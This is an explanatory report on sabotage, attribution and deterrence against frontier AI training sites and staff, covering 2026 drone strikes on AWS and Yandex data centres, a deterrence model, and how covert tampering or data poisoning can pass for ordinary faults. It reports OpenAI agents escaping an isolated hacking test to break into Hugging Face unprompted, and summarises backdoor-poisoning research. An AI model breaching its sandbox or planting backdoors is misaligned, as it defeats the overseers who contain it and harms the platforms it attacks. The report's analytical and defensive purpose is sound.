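# Attribution and deterrence of sabotage against frontier AI training facilities and personnel

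## Sabotage, attribution and deterrence in outline

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies make these models, using a small number of very large data centres and relatively few specialists, and both the buildings and the people have become targets. Sabotage means deliberately harming or disrupting one of these facilities, the computation inside it, or the people who work on it. Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. Deterrence means dissuading future attackers.

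A victim cannot punish an attacker it has not identified, so people usually discuss attribution and deterrence together. But deterrence does not always depend on investigating who was responsible, because some defences discourage attackers whoever they are, and some attackers identify themselves.

### Training facilities and the people who run them

Developers train a model by passing data through it in an enormous number of calculations, which gradually adjust the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. This process, called a training run, lasts weeks or months. A training facility is a data centre whose chips perform these calculations. The chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so builders pack them close together on fast connections, which means supplying a great deal of electricity and cooling to one place. Engineers periodically save a checkpoint,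 a copy of the partly trained model from which they can resume after a failure.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates the power capacity of the largest sites in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). As of November 2026, the largest is Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, whose computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects roughly one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. It bases them on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, which suggests that owners can hide little about sites this large.

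Few places can supply that much power quickly, and few companies can pay for it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that intelligence services have targeted telecoms and data infrastructure for decades. It says the new factors are how much value is concentrated in a single facility and how fast losing it could become a strategic disadvantage. Developers in the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation behind frontier models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which draws on Epoch's database.

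The concentration has limits that affect what an attack could achieve. A large data centre often does many jobs at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and serving its users, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Damage to a large site might therefore interrupt customer service or an experiment without affecting the flagship training run. Epoch AI also thinks frontier developers probably do not use most of the world's AI chips, so replacements exist, though other organisations hold them and they are spread over many sites.

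Developers are also learning to spread one run over several buildings and campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes this as a growing focus for the industry. Developers may have little choice, because the largest runs could outgrow any single site. Epoch AI projected that, if trends held, the largest run could within two years use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing capacity based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip), while the most powerful site it expected in 2026 would have 1.4 million. Single sites are still growing, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

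Ownership complicates both attribution and deterrence. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. An attack on a rented site therefore has at least two victims, and each may hold part of the evidence. Both are usually private companies. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* reports that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The damage therefore normally falls on a company, while the power to respond with sanctions or force belongs to governments.

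Skilled people are scarce too. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000. *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's (2026) organisation chart for The Information, put that company's staff at around 3,000 in May, ten times the number in December 2023. These totals include far more people than the researchers and engineers who can carry out a frontier training run, and outsiders cannot easily tell how small that group is. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), the leading companies recruit from the same small pool, and their research depends on trust, institutional knowledge and long-standing teams. Axios was writing about departures to rivals, which can already interrupt projects, but when threats drive someone out of the field, every company in it loses access to that person's skills.

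### How sabotage differs from theft, protest and war

Sabotage deprives a developer of something, such as a building, weeks of computation, or employees' willingness to come to work. Copying model weights, by contrast, leaves the owner with a working model, and the thief does best if nobody ever notices. The damage from sabotage need not be visible. Secretly altering a training run so that it produces a worse model is sabotage, even if every machine is still running.

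Covert access is harder to classify, because the same foothold in a network can be used for espionage or sabotage. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, cites warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored actors are already placing themselves on critical-infrastructure networks so that they can disrupt them in a crisis. At that stage there has been an intrusion but no sabotage, and the victim has to guess what the intruder intends.

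Protest works through persuasion, votes and courts. Several US counties have moratoriums on new data centres, and Brookings reports that bills for statewide ones are advancing. A moratorium can delay a site for longer than a fire would, but it is ordinary politics. A blockade at the gate falls between protest and sabotage, because it disrupts on purpose but destroys nothing.

Open war can cause the same damage as sabotage, but different rules apply. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and Ukrainian drones hit three belonging to the Russian company Yandex in October. In both cases the attacker was easy to identify, and the legal question was whether each site was a military objective, meaning an object that the law of war allows an enemy to attack because it contributes to military action.

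### Five kinds of attacker

Armed forces attack with weapons, usually during an open conflict, and they may intend the attack to send a message. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* explains Ukraine's strikes on Yandex as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres.

Covert services, mainly intelligence agencies, prefer attacks that their governments can deny. They often work through a proxy, a person or group that acts for a state but that the state can disown. They also have the most to gain from a false flag, evidence planted to make the attack look like someone else's work.

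Political extremists use violence for a cause without state backing, and they can threaten staff as easily as buildings. But disliking AI is very different from attacking it. After an Iranian official threatened AI data centres in late 2026, Americans on the social network X suggested their local ones as targets. *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers*, in Tom's Hardware, treated many of the posts as jokes.

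Insiders are employees, contractors or suppliers who misuse their legitimate access. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors when it filed to sell shares in October 2026 that people might seek jobs there under false identities and that outsiders might pressure its employees. The company was concerned about losing confidential data, but access that lets someone copy a file sometimes also lets them damage it.

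The newest kind of attacker is an AI agent, a model that carries out a long series of actions on a computer by itself, acting without authority. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be in an isolated test of their hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform in the AI industry. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, a newsletter article that draws on OpenAI's own report, says no human told them to. Hugging Face is not a frontier training facility and the agents were not trying to wreck it, so the case is a precedent for unauthorised attack more than for sabotage. Anthropic's filing, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, describes the same general danger, saying that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

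One attack can involve several of these. A covert service may recruit an insider, or encourage an extremist who does not know whom he is helping.

### Three senses of attribution

Investigators, courts and governments all speak of attribution, and they want different kinds of proof.

Technical attribution traces an attack to machines, tools and accounts, and if possible to the people behind them. The evidence can include logs, malicious code or drone debris. Analysts normally attach a level of confidence to their conclusions. They may be sure which group wrote the code but much less sure who gave the order.

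Legal attribution assigns responsibility under a body of law. To convict a person in the United States or Britain, a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt with admissible evidence. Secret intelligence that fully convinces an analyst may therefore be useless in a trial. To hold a state responsible, the victim has to show that the attackers were linked to the state, for instance that they were its officials or acted on its instructions.

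Public attribution means openly naming the party held responsible. A government or company chooses whether to do it, and no rule fixes how much proof it must have first. In practice, it needs enough evidence to persuade its intended audience without revealing how it found out. A government may also know who attacked and choose not to say so publicly.

Technical, public and legal attribution can be separate questions even when no culprit is hiding. OpenAI has said publicly that its own agents broke into Hugging Face, and outside investigators have estimated how many took part. That settles the technical and public questions fairly well, but not who is legally responsible for an intrusion that no human ordered.

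### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial dissuades an attacker by making success unlikely, through guards and access controls, or of little use, through spare capacity. A Ukrainian web-hosting company, MiroHost, lost its Kyiv data centre to a Russian attack on 23 September 2026, but only about one in 20 clients was affected because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Stokel-Walker describes the case in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, a Scientific American article that Interfax-Ukraine published in translation. A frontier developer would find this harder to copy. It can store checkpoints anywhere, but to resume the training run it needs another very large cluster of chips, and few of those are idle.

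Deterrence by punishment dissuades an attacker by threatening a penalty afterwards, such as prison, sanctions or a military strike. It works only if the victim can identify the attacker and is willing to punish them. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other from pursuing dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

### When an attack pays

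A simple model puts both kinds of deterrence into one sum. Let *s* be the chance that the attack succeeds, *B* the benefit to the attacker if it does, and *c* the cost of mounting it. Let *a* be the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, *r* the chance that the victim then responds, and *P* the penalty that the response inflicts. The attack pays when

*sB* − *c* − *arP* > 0

This example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units: *s* = 0.6, *B* = 100, *c* = 10, *a* = 0.5, *r* = 0.4 and *P* = 200. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 100 = 60, the cost is 10 and the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 200 = 40, so the attacker's expected net gain is 10. Each later row of the table applies only the change shown to these original numbers.

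| Change (invented numbers) | *sB* | *c* | *arP* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 40 | +10 |
| *a* rises to 0.8 | 60 | 10 | 64 | −14 |
| *s* falls to 0.4 | 40 | 10 | 40 | −10 |
| *B* falls to 80 | 48 | 10 | 40 | −2 |
| *a* rises to 0.8, *r* falls to 0.25 | 60 | 10 | 40 | +10 |

Either better attribution or better security is enough on its own to stop this attack. Spare capacity, which lowers *B*, is only just enough. In the last row, the victim has become much better at identifying attackers but more reluctant to respond, so the attacker's incentive is unchanged. Because *a*, *r* and *P* multiply, the expected penalty is zero if any of them is zero. Deterrence would then depend entirely on denial, and with these numbers the defender would need to reduce *s* to below 0.1.

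The model leaves a good deal out. It treats *a* as one number, but a victim may know enough to impose sanctions and far too little to convict anyone. It also assumes that the victim will not punish an innocent state. If the victim is likely to blame a particular state whether or not it is responsible, that state gains less by holding back, so the threat of punishment deters it less.

The sum also describes some attackers badly, including those who want to be known. The threat that set off the jokes on X came from Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, who told CNN that Iran would strike American economic targets if the war resumed, and named AI data centres as a possible target. His threat was itself an attempt at deterrence by punishment, which works only if everybody knows who would carry out the punishment. For such an attacker, being identified is partly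 a benefit. He may still fear retaliation, so the penalty term remains, but better forensics will not change his mind.

Other attackers do not fear punishment. An extremist who expects to die or go to prison has already accepted *P*. An AI agent has no liberty or property to lose. A government can penalise the company that built it, which gives the company a reason to contain its agents but does not change the agents' own behaviour. Defenders have to rely mainly on denial against attackers like these.

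Attackers also misjudge the odds, and they decide whether to attack based on their own estimates. If the true value of *a* is 0.8 and an attacker believes it is 0.5, he may go ahead with an attack that will, on average, leave him worse off, and the victim still suffers it. A secret defence cannot deter an attack, though it may defeat one. To deter attackers, a defender has to reveal some of its strength, which also gives them information about what they would have to get past.

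## Military strikes on data centres in 2026

In 2026, data centres became targets of drones and missiles in two wars. Iran struck Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the Gulf, and from September Russia and Ukraine bombed each other's data centres. Nobody has reported that any of these sites was training a frontier model, but two of them housed the machines on which the Russian company Yandex trains its models. Iran has also threatened a planned site in which OpenAI is a partner.

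### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain the same morning, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems had caused further damage. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported failures in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. AWS advised customers to activate their disaster-recovery plans and rely on backups stored elsewhere, according to Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus*.

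In September AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites damaged in the strikes. The Iranian news agency Mehr, summarising a TIME article, dates the notice to 15 September, six and a half months after the strikes. In the same notice, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, AWS said that most customers had resumed work in other regions. An AI developer whose only checkpoints were in a bombed data centre would lose the training run.

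Iran was open about its role. Its Fars News Agency said on Telegram that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify what such centres did for the enemy's military and intelligence services. RUSI attributes the same explanation to the Revolutionary Guard, the branch of Iran's armed forces that answers directly to its supreme leader. The justification is odd because it implies that Iran did not know whether the site served a military purpose. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used these sites for military work, and interprets the attack mostly as a message to anyone who supports American military power.

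Iran had some grounds for suspicion. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including, Kahn notes, the use of Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. But Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government operations inside the United States. He acknowledged that contractors' data, or data with no operational use, might have been in the damaged buildings. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim. A week later, it was still unclear whether the strikes had interrupted any American military work.

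The claim about Bahrain is also doubtful because, if RUSI is right about the debris, Iran took credit for an accident, which a government at war might do to look precise and determined. Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, a Slovenian newspaper article from late November, still describes Iran's intention there as unclear. The evidence that Iran meant to hit the UAE sites is better. RUSI points out that Iran had been hitting its targets in the Gulf fairly precisely and that its drones could easily hit something as large as a data centre. RUSI also cites a list of "legitimate targets" that another Iranian agency, Tasnim, published after the strikes, which included AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. The list is weaker evidence than the precision, since Iran could have drawn it up to justify the strikes afterwards.

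Iran struck Amazon's Bahrain site again on 21 July, this time saying it did so because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence, according to Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*. That settles the aim of the July attack, but it doesn't establish that the March attack was deliberate. Goldman dates the first attack on the site to 30 April, whereas RUSI dates it to 1 March. Either Goldman's date is a mistake or there was another attack between March and July.

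Several writers have called the March strikes the first of their kind. RUSI claims only that nobody had previously used physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure. Kahn makes the broader claim that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict, which seems to be wrong. *Ukrainian Forces Hit Data Center in Russian-occupied Prymorsk* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported on 13 February that Ukraine's drone forces had struck a data centre in occupied territory. The forces said it was one of three targets that supported Russian energy, aviation or communications.

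### Strikes in Iran and the threat to Stargate UAE

The United States and Israel attacked data centres too. According to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, which relays a Bloomberg report, they hit sites in Tehran linked to the Revolutionary Guard within days of the Amazon strikes. The nonprofit Holistic Resilience counted at least two, according to Pulse. It is unclear which side hit a data centre first, though Goldman describes an American attack on an Iranian one as a response to Iran's. By August, he counted at least five data centres in the Gulf region that Iran or the United States had attacked.

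Iran also named targets that it had not yet struck. Goldman reports that the Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 technology sites in the region, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armed forces. Iran explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi in which OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco are partners. Kahn says it would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, which makes it the closest to a frontier training facility among Iran's declared targets.

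The original plan was for the UAE campus to cover ten square miles. The Council on Foreign Relations now says the project is reportedly under review, citing a Reuters report of 11 September that the UAE was revising its plan after the Iranian attacks. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and a government could have other reasons to change a project of that size. But if fear of Iran contributed, Iran achieved part of the effect of a strike without attacking the campus.

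Some investors and insurers have become more cautious. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told Goldman that some clients were reconsidering whether to go ahead and that some insurers would not take on certain risks. Goldman nevertheless found that the Gulf states were still rich and committed to AI, and in March Kahn thought that the region's cheap energy and abundant funding were as attractive as before.

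Rezaei warned in October that Iran would also strike the undersea cables connecting the region's data centres if the war resumed. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google run data centres in the Gulf, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues that none of them can reasonably promise customers that the disruption will not recur.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres on 23 September, when it destroyed MiroHost's site in Kyiv. Within about two weeks it had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, some more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). One strike on a building in a Kyiv business centre killed four people and cut off the internet for 100,000 households, as TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026)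 reports.

Moscow gave a military reason for each target. According to the Russian technology site CNews, for example, the defence ministry said that the company De Novo processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, that New-Telco was a key exchange point for the Ukrainian defence ministry's internet traffic, and that United DC provided international connections for the security services. These claims are specific, but they come from the attacker. Even if true, they could leave out most of what the sites did, since a telecoms company's network can carry civilian as well as military traffic. Meduza writes that many people see the strikes as part of a wider campaign to wear down the population and destroy the economy.

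Ukraine responded on 8 October with a drone attack that started a fire at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, and shut the site down completely. Its drones hit a second Yandex site, at Kaluga, on 9 October (10 October according to TechRadar), and a third, at Vladimir, on 11 October. The Vladimir site also shut down completely. On 14 October they struck a data centre at Balakovo that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main domestic rival in AI. On 18 October they hit one in the St Petersburg area that serves the social network VKontakte. Sberbank and VKontakte's owner said their services kept running.

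*Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, which measured Yandex's connectivity on the first day at about 70% of normal. Payment services, online shops and ride-hailing were disrupted, and some Russian courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex had rehearsed for an accident that disabled one of its data centres, but according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), it was not prepared to lose three within four days. Engineers who plan for accidents can usually assume that distant sites will not fail at the same time, but an attacker can deliberately target several of them.

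People soon exaggerated some of the effects. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, suggested that the strikes had reduced bot activity on social media, which others quickly disputed. Automated traffic from Yandex's networks did collapse, but TechRadar explains that most of it probably came from programs that index web pages and collect data, rather than fake accounts spreading propaganda.

### The damage to Yandex's supercomputers

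Yandex's three supercomputers were the part of the target that mattered for AI. The company uses them to run services such as translation and to train its language model, YandexGPT. The table gives their speeds in petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second) and their places in the Top500 ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, as CNews reports them.

| Machine | Site | Speed (petaflops) | Rank, November 2021 | Rank, June 2026 |
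|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Sasovo | 21.53 | 19 | 101 |
| Galushkin | Vladimir | 16.02 | 36 | 134 |
| Lyapunov | Sasovo | 12.81 | 40 | 161 |

All three use Nvidia's A100 chip, which dates from 2020. When Yandex revealed the machines in 2021, Sergei Abramov, a Russian supercomputing specialist, estimated in the business newspaper Vedomosti that Chervonenkis might have cost $7–10 million, which is tiny by a frontier developer's standards. Sberbank says that it and Yandex trail the leaders in AI by up to nine months, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russian AI is as much as three to five years behind. Sberbank sells an AI model and so has a reason to prefer the smaller number, but on either estimate these were not frontier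 machines.

Yandex's chips may still have been hard to replace. Western sanctions restrict Russia's access to advanced chips, and Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September that difficulty buying them was the main reason Russia lagged behind. A developer that can order new chips would lose less than Yandex if its old ones were destroyed.

It is not certain that Yandex lost any supercomputers. After the fire at Sasovo, Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* gave the machines a low chance of survival. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, said that the October strikes had set Russia far behind in the AI race. Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian summary of a Politico article, quotes Oleg Shakirov, a cybersecurity policy researcher, as saying that nobody really knew the extent of the damage, but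 that it was probably considerable because two data centres were still out of action.

On 26 October Yandex commented on the supercomputers for the first time since the strikes, saying that none had been damaged and that it had already moved them to new sites. Kommersant, another Russian business newspaper, presented this as the company's claim, and no outside inspection appears to have confirmed it. Yandex has customers and shareholders to reassure, and OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, a newsletter article by a scholar of war, accuses Russia of an information campaign to make the strikes look unimportant. But the fire at Sasovo affected only part of the site, and the people who predicted that the machines were lost relied on little more than pictures of smoke. The company's account is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if every chip survived, the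 Sasovo machines could not have worked from 8 October until Yandex had set them up elsewhere, which it was still doing more than two weeks later.

Besides these three supercomputers, Yandex uses some of its ordinary servers to train models. Valery Stromov, who runs its voice-assistant business, told Forbes in September that an automatic system moves some servers from answering users in the daytime to training models at night. Destroying a data centre of ordinary servers could therefore slow training even if the supercomputers were spared.

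Yandex has disclosed more about its customers' data. Vedomosti reported that the company had restored access to 90.47% of the data clients stored in its cloud by 23 October, and on 2 December Yandex put the figure at more than 97%. According to Vedomosti's summary of the company's account, Yandex opened a new zone for this data in 13 days, which normally takes months, rebuilt racks of storage drives and pieced together damaged fragments of files. It also said that clients who had used its backup tools lost nothing. By the company's own figures, almost 3% of clients' cloud data was still inaccessible after nearly two months. Most experts had predicted that repairs would take months or even years. That may still prove true of the buildings, since Yandex restored its services largely by moving those services elsewhere.

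### Known attackers, uncertain aims

Exilenova+ and Astra, two groups that analyse videos and other public material, identified the target at Sasovo as a Yandex data centre before the company did. Yandex acknowledged an "incident" and a power failure but did not mention drones. Neither Ukraine's military nor the regional authorities had confirmed the strike when the Kyiv Independent published *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Still, nobody seriously suggested that anyone but Ukraine had sent the drones. In a war between two neighbours, the direction of the attack and the choice of target leave few other suspects.

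The intended target was harder to establish. The data centre stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool factory, and Yandex has occupied part of Sasta's former premises since 2014. Sasta says that Russian defence companies use its equipment, and it has been under British sanctions since 2024. A drone aimed at the factory could have set fire to the data centre, and on the first day neither Meduza nor the Kyiv Independent concluded which of the two was the target.

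Ukraine might have hit one data centre by accident while attacking the factory next door, but it is very unlikely to have hit five in eleven days by mistake. It could still have been aiming at both the factory and Yandex on the first night. Soon afterwards, a senior official familiar with the operation told Politico anonymously that the Ukrainians had wanted to show the Russians that two could play that game.

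It is less certain that Ukraine was trying to damage Russian AI in particular. Reuters said the attacks appeared to target Moscow's AI ambitions. The choice of Balakovo supports this, because Sberbank's site there was due to host Russia's largest supercomputer from 2027. But all three of Yandex's supercomputers were at Sasovo and Vladimir, so hitting Kaluga did not affect them, and VKontakte is a social network. According to Antena 3, Ukraine wanted to disrupt military planning and communications. Ukraine may have had all of these aims, and outside observers cannot tell from the strikes alone which mattered most.

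RUSI lists a similar mix of possible motives for Iran. Attacking Amazon imposed costs on the Gulf states and American investors, might have weakened or revealed something about American military computing, and disrupted daily life enough to make people there feel the war's effects. RUSI also says that a junior commander, rather than Iran's leaders, may have chosen the targets, but considers this largely irrelevant to the strategic questions. This possibility matters more for deterrence, because threatening a government's leaders does little to restrain an officer who acts without asking them.

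These doubts complicate any promise to punish attacks on AI facilities. A government has to decide whether its promise covers an attack aimed at the factory next door, or at a payment system running in the same building. Experts also dispute whether strikes in both wars were lawful, which depends partly on intent.

### Retaliation without restraint

Russia continued its attacks after Ukraine's reply. On 22 November its defence ministry announced that Russian drones had hit the server rooms of MKM Telecom, and said the aim was to disrupt the logistics and communications of Ukraine's forces. Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine* notes that the ministry did not disclose the site's location. In the night before 2 December, Russian drones struck a data centre in Dnipro. The ministry said the centre provided connections that the Ukrainian army used to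 process intelligence and satellite images. CNews could not establish the extent of the damage.

Governments and journalists have named about 22 attacks so far in 2026. That figure counts each of the eight Ukrainian companies once and the Bahrain site twice, and it relies partly on Russian claims. It includes attacks on cloud, telecoms and web-hosting sites as well as AI sites. Drones reportedly reached a building that housed working AI supercomputers only at Sasovo and Vladimir.

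Iran struck Amazon's site in Bahrain in March, the United States and Israel hit data centres in Tehran, and Iran attacked the Bahrain site again in July. The attacks continued even though, in the simple model of when an attack is worthwhile, the chances of identification and of a response were both close to one.

The small extra penalty for striking data centres may explain this. Russia and Ukraine were already bombing each other's refineries, power stations, ports and online retailers when they began striking data centres. An attacker in that position has to consider only the extra retaliation for hitting one more kind of target, and the enemy may have few punishments left that it is not already using. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex could be seen as an attempt to create an extra penalty by responding in kind.

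It is too early to say that Ukraine's attempt at deterrence failed completely. CNews lists more Russian strikes on data centres in September than in all the time since, which might mean that Ukraine's reply had some effect. But the list omits the strike on MKM Telecom, so it may omit others. A drop in strikes could also have other explanations. Russia may have hit the most convenient targets first, and Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine has been moving some of its digital infrastructure underground.

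Russia has started preparing for more losses, which is a form of deterrence by denial. On 2 November President Vladimir Putin signed a decree requiring every commercial data-centre operator to reserve 10% of its capacity. According to Vedomosti, the reserve would keep an approved list of online services running during attacks and internet shutdowns.

These strikes all took place during armed conflicts, so they don't show what would happen in peacetime. A state that bombed an American training facility today would start or risk a war, so it would face a far larger extra penalty than Russia did for striking one more building in Kyiv. OBrien nevertheless expects data centres to become targets in conflicts short of war as governments learn how much depends on them. Attackers in those conflicts would have more reason to hide their identity than Iran, Russia or Ukraine had in 2026.

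## Telling sabotage of a training run from an ordinary fault

Covert interference with a training run is harder to recognise than a drone strike on a data centre, because large runs break down several times a day from ordinary faults. A saboteur who wants to continue will try to make the damage look like another of these faults, and the developer won't look for a culprit until it realises the damage was deliberate.

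### Where tampering could happen

Published lists cover many of the same threats. *Digital Deterrence Architecture for the Protection of AI Data Centers* (2026), from the think tank TRENDS Research, lists stolen or altered models, poisoned training data, disruption of power and cooling through the computers that control them, and compromised components or firmware (the software built into a device). *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation.

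Sabotage of data, software, chips, power or cooling can resemble an ordinary fault. Training data contains errors, software has bugs, chips wear out, and power and cooling fluctuate. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that the speed of its largest training run varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat affected the chips. It also reported that the site's power use could change by tens of megawatts in an instant when tens of thousands of chips started or paused together.

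Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have modelled how rival states might degrade each other's AI capacity. According to Help Net Security's article on their work, *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, attacks on cooling, power controls and supply chains leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does. They can also leave less evidence that an attack took place.

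### How often large runs fail innocently

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Over 54 days it counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, and the other 419 came to about one every three hours. Automatic systems dealt with nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures, also from Meta, for a recurring job on about 32,000 chips.

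| | Llama 3 | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 16,000 | about 32,000 |
| Unexpected interruptions | 419 | 678 |
| Share that Meta linked to hardware | 78% | 78% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 48 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 37 (with other numerical errors) |

The later job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The figure for Llama 3 was nearly four, assuming the usual eight chips per server. The machines had become more reliable, but larger runs still stop more often because they use more of them. For 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes, which they call an estimate in one place and production data in another. Scaling the rate from the 32,000-chip job gives about one every 50 minutes, so the 18-minute figure is probably best treated as rough. At either rate, engineers would see dozens of failures a day.

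Even a sudden change in the pattern of failures can have an ordinary cause. Faults in PCIe devices, the components that plug into a server's main internal connection, had been negligible in Meta's earlier training but caused 18% of the interruptions in the later job, partly because of a firmware bug in storage drives.

Symptoms don't reliably reveal causes either. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted a month of incidents in the Chinese company's larger training jobs by cause. Infrastructure problems caused 21 of the 26 freezes, and mistakes in the engineers' code caused the other five. Infrastructure also caused 21 of the 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it shouldn't, and code caused the other 41.

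ByteDance's staff also deliberately restarted jobs 9,582 times over three months to adjust code or data. If a fault appears just after such a change, Wan and colleagues say, it is difficult to tell whether the new code or the machines caused it. An unauthorised change would be hidden among thousands of authorised ones.

Neither company's tables have a category for sabotage. Undetected sabotage of one of these jobs would appear as a hardware defect or a software bug, or perhaps among the seven interruptions that Meta listed as unknown in its later job.

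### Silent data corruption

Most faults stop the run or produce an error message. In silent data corruption, a chip computes wrongly without reporting an error, so this is the ordinary fault that most resembles sabotage. It usually comes from a hidden defect that affects results only under certain conditions, such as high temperature, or after long use. Meta had six cases during Llama 3 training, or one every nine days. Google estimated one every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

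Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon, trained identical models on healthy servers and on 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent corruption. Because they configured the software so that all healthy servers produced exactly the same numbers, any difference had to come from faulty hardware. On some servers the errors came in bursts, with long stretches of correct results in between.

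During the main phase of training, the loss, an error score that falls as a model improves, stayed similar on the faulty and healthy servers, but the weights gradually diverged. In fine-tuning, a shorter phase of further training, most of the faulty servers produced models about as good as those from the healthy ones. On a few servers, the loss suddenly jumped, and in some cases the weights ended up useless. A normal loss curve is therefore poor evidence that every calculation was correct, and a difference in weights doesn't prove that the model is worse.

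One bad chip can affect an entire run, because the machines combine their results at every step. Wan and colleagues point out that this also makes it harder to find where the error began. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible for one silent fault. At Meta, investigators traced the 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case they noticed that 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, had jumped to enormous values, and they worked out which server had been handling those weights.

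### Poisoned training data

A training run on poisoned data may finish on time with no fault. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much poisoned data an attacker would need to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The main experiment used a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish.

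The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is normal practice. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times.

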